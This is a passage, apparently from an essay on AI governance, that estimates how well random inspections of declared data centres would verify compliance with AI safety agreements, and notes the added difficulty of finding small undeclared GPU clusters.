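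Sampling is cheaper and less intrusive, and it works well for rules that violators would break often or for long periods. For example, an agreement might require developers to test their systems for dangerous abilities. If 15 of 300 sites were ignoring that rule and a visit to any of them would reveal it, 60 random visits a year would have about a 97% chance of catching at least one of them. Those visits would need only 20 inspectors. If just one site were breaking the rule, the chance of catching it would be 20%.

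Visiting a sample of sites is therefore a reasonable way to check whether companies generally follow safety procedures, but a poor way to enforce a ban on individual training runs. Enforcing such a ban would require recording devices at every large site. Once those devices were reliable, inspectors could check them at a random sample of sites, and the staff might be closer to 20 than to 1,200. Until then, enforcing the ban would take far more people per site than the OPCW has ever used.

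These estimates cover only declared data centres. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find undeclared ones with about 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed their limit in 12 days, and hiring more inspectors for declared sites would not help find it.
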